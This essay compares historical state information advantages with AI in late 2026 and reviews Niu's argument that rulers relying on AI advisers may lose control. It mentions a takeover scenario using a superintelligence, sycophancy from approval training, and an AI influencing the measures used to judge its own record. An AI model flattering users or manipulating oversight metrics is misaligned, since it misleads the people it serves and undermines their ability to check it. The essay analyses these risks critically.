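AI can now do some things no human expert had managed, so the case for a historically new gap depends mostly on who has access to that AI. Most of this ability is sold to the public, and governments buy it from the same companies as everyone else. If a state and its citizens both use AI that thinks better than any person, both can solve harder problems and the gap between them may not change. The essay *Building Political Superintelligence* is more hopeful, arguing that AI could give every human being "a sort of political superintelligence, if we shape it right", and make representatives more faithful to the people who elect them.

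A state could have more AI than its citizens, or better AI, and these advantages are very different in Miles's model. Suppose a government runs a million copies of a model whose ideas average 100, while a citizens' group runs ten copies of the same model. The government's best idea should score 197 and the group's 131, though the true difference would be smaller because copies of one model think alike. Now suppose the government has sole use of a model whose ideas average 200. An average idea from one copy would score higher than the best idea that a million copies of the public's model are likely to produce.

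A state that can run more copies of an AI model than its citizens can is like a state with more staff. Pharaohs, Swedish kings and the Stasi all had far more staff than anyone who opposed them, so only the size of this advantage would be new. If the state had a better model that nobody else could use, that would be a new kind of advantage, because the public could not make up the difference by hiring, pooling its money or working longer.

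Falling costs would erode a lead in quality unless the state kept renewing it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of computing for a fixed AI task will fall at least fourfold a year, even if progress at the frontier stops. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 in six years, which a newspaper could afford, and just under $1,000 in ten, which many individuals could afford. They make an exception for contests in which each side needs the best model available, such as attacking and defending computer systems. A citizen who resists a hostile government may be in such a contest.

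A government that wanted a lasting lead would therefore have to stop anyone else from reaching the same level. The American export controls of June 2026 fell far short of this, because they only briefly restricted one company's models. *By Strong Default* imagines that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, builds the first superintelligence and the head of the training programme seizes power. This scenario requires a lead so large that rival companies and foreign governments could not respond in time, and it assumes that superior thinking overcomes every practical obstacle. Genewein and his co-authors expect even a superintelligence to face limits set by physics and the difficulty of some computations. A superintelligence would also still need soldiers or machines to enforce its owner's orders.

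### Six cases compared

| Case | Access lag | Labour ratio | Ceiling | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scribal states, such as ancient Egypt | Indefinite for most farmers | Strongly favours the state | Similar for trained people | Fields, herds and harvests, with much cheating |
| Statistics in eighteenth-century Sweden | 15 years for the population total, nearly 70 for regular reports | Thousands of priests and officials against a few scholars | Similar | Nearly everyone, with errors |
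| Cryptography in the 1970s | About 2 to 16 years for the known discoveries | Full-time teams against a few dozen academics | Slightly higher for the agencies and IBM, until outsiders caught up | Mainly foreign messages |
| The Stasi in 1989 | Up to about 40 years, until the files opened in 1992 | 91,000 staff against some 2,500 active opponents | Similar | Cards on about five million East Germans, few of whom it watched closely |
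| Late 2026 | Weeks or months for most models, unknown for secret work on codes | Favours whoever can pay for the most compute | Similar for the state and paying customers, higher inside the companies | Most digital communication, where the state has access to it |
| Hypothetical superhuman AI that only a state can use | Indefinite, if the state can stop others from catching up | The equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion extra workers for the state | Far higher for the state than for any group of people | Nearly everything people write or record, but not what they keep to themselves |

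States have long had information well before their citizens, more people to work on it, and wide surveillance coverage. The Stasi, for example, had about 36 employees for every active opponent. A state able to solve much harder problems than its citizens can would be new, and is still hypothetical. In late 2026, AI companies are closer to that position than any government is, though their lead over their customers is probably a matter of months.

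As with the list of cryptographic discoveries, any lead that a state never revealed is missing from this table.

### The emperor's red ink

The hypothetical case also assumes that the ruler benefits from whatever his AI works out, but *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) argues that he could end up governing less than before. Niu distinguishes the right to make a decision from the ability to process the information behind it, and shows how Chinese emperors kept the right while their officials acquired the ability.

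In the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court and told the emperor it was a horse. Some officials agreed, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later had the honest ones prosecuted, and the court became too frightened to contradict him. Niu compares this with training language models on people's approval, which can teach a model to agree with a user who is wrong.

Tang emperors wanted faster communication with their generals, so they let palace eunuchs carry urgent documents past the slow civil service. The eunuchs gradually gained the power to decide which reports the emperor saw first. They could influence his decisions without forging anything, for example by holding back news of a famine until he had approved a military campaign. An AI search tool that picks ten documents out of a million for a minister has a similar influence over what the minister thinks about.

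The first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 so that he could rule alone. There was too much paperwork for one man, and secretaries came to attach a suggested reply to each document for the emperor to approve. He could refuse, but then he had to work out a better answer himself, so the drafts usually became the decisions. A president given a fluent AI memo must also either approve it or work out a better answer.

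These cases show how a ruler can lose control of his own government, but the officials in them had other sources of power. The Tang eunuchs, for example, commanded the palace army. An AI that drafts memos has no soldiers, and a ruler who distrusts it can get a second opinion at any hour from a rival company's model, an option Ming emperors did not have.

Niu's statistical evidence is much weaker. It covers ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024, with 80 observations, each for one country in one year. Niu compared the quality of each government's online services with whether a public database recorded any AI failure in that country the following year. An improvement of 0.1 on the United Nations' 0-to-1 scale was associated with a drop of about 10 percentage points in the chance of a recorded failure. Niu suggests that efficient administrations absorb failures before the public hears about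 them.

With so few countries, the plausible range runs from a fall of about 21 points to a rise of about 1. The result is statistically significant only by a lenient standard. A second method gives a result that meets the usual standard, but it could use only six of the countries. There was no clear link with the number of failures per person. Niu admits that the figures can't show whether a government is hiding its failures or has fewer of them.

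A larger problem is that neither measure has much to do with rulers, so the figures provide almost no evidence about whether leaders lose their understanding when they rely on AI. A country can have excellent online tax forms and a president who never uses AI, and the database counts failures that became public, whether or not a government was responsible.

Niu's recent cases are more useful. In one, the Dutch tax authority looked for fraud in childcare benefits with a risk-scoring system that treated dual nationality as one warning sign. Staff had the authority to review each file, but families the system marked as high-risk found it nearly impossible to clear themselves. This is good evidence that officials defer to a machine, even one far less capable than today's AI.

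Australia's Robodebt scheme, which automatically demanded repayments from people on welfare, fits the theory less well. Niu argues that automation shielded the government from the effects of its own policy. But ministers had plenty of information about those effects and chose not to act on it. People complained loudly within months of the scheme's expansion in 2016, newspapers reported the complaints, and ministers kept the scheme going for about three more years.

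The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* recalls that Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, feared leaders would come to replace human reason with algorithms they could not understand. If he was right, the largest gap in understanding would be between AI and everyone else, including presidents. That should not reassure ordinary citizens much, because rulers have long profited from experts they could not follow. A king did not need to understand siege engineering to take a town, and a president could win an election with a strategy he could not explain.

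Rulers could safely rely on experts when they could tell whether the expert was serving them. A king could see whether a town had fallen. He would find it harder to judge advice about a reform that takes twenty years to work, and Rost adds that a far more capable AI system could influence the measures people use to judge its record. On such questions, a ruler who relies on AI would have trouble telling whether it is serving him, and citizens have the same problem with the ruler.

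Niu proposes ways to make such advice easier to question. An AI system would keep a list of the documents it found but left out, with a reason for each, and every important draft would come with a written case against it. Both would help a ruler see what he was signing, but he could keep them to himself, so citizens would benefit only if a court or a legislature also had the right to read them.
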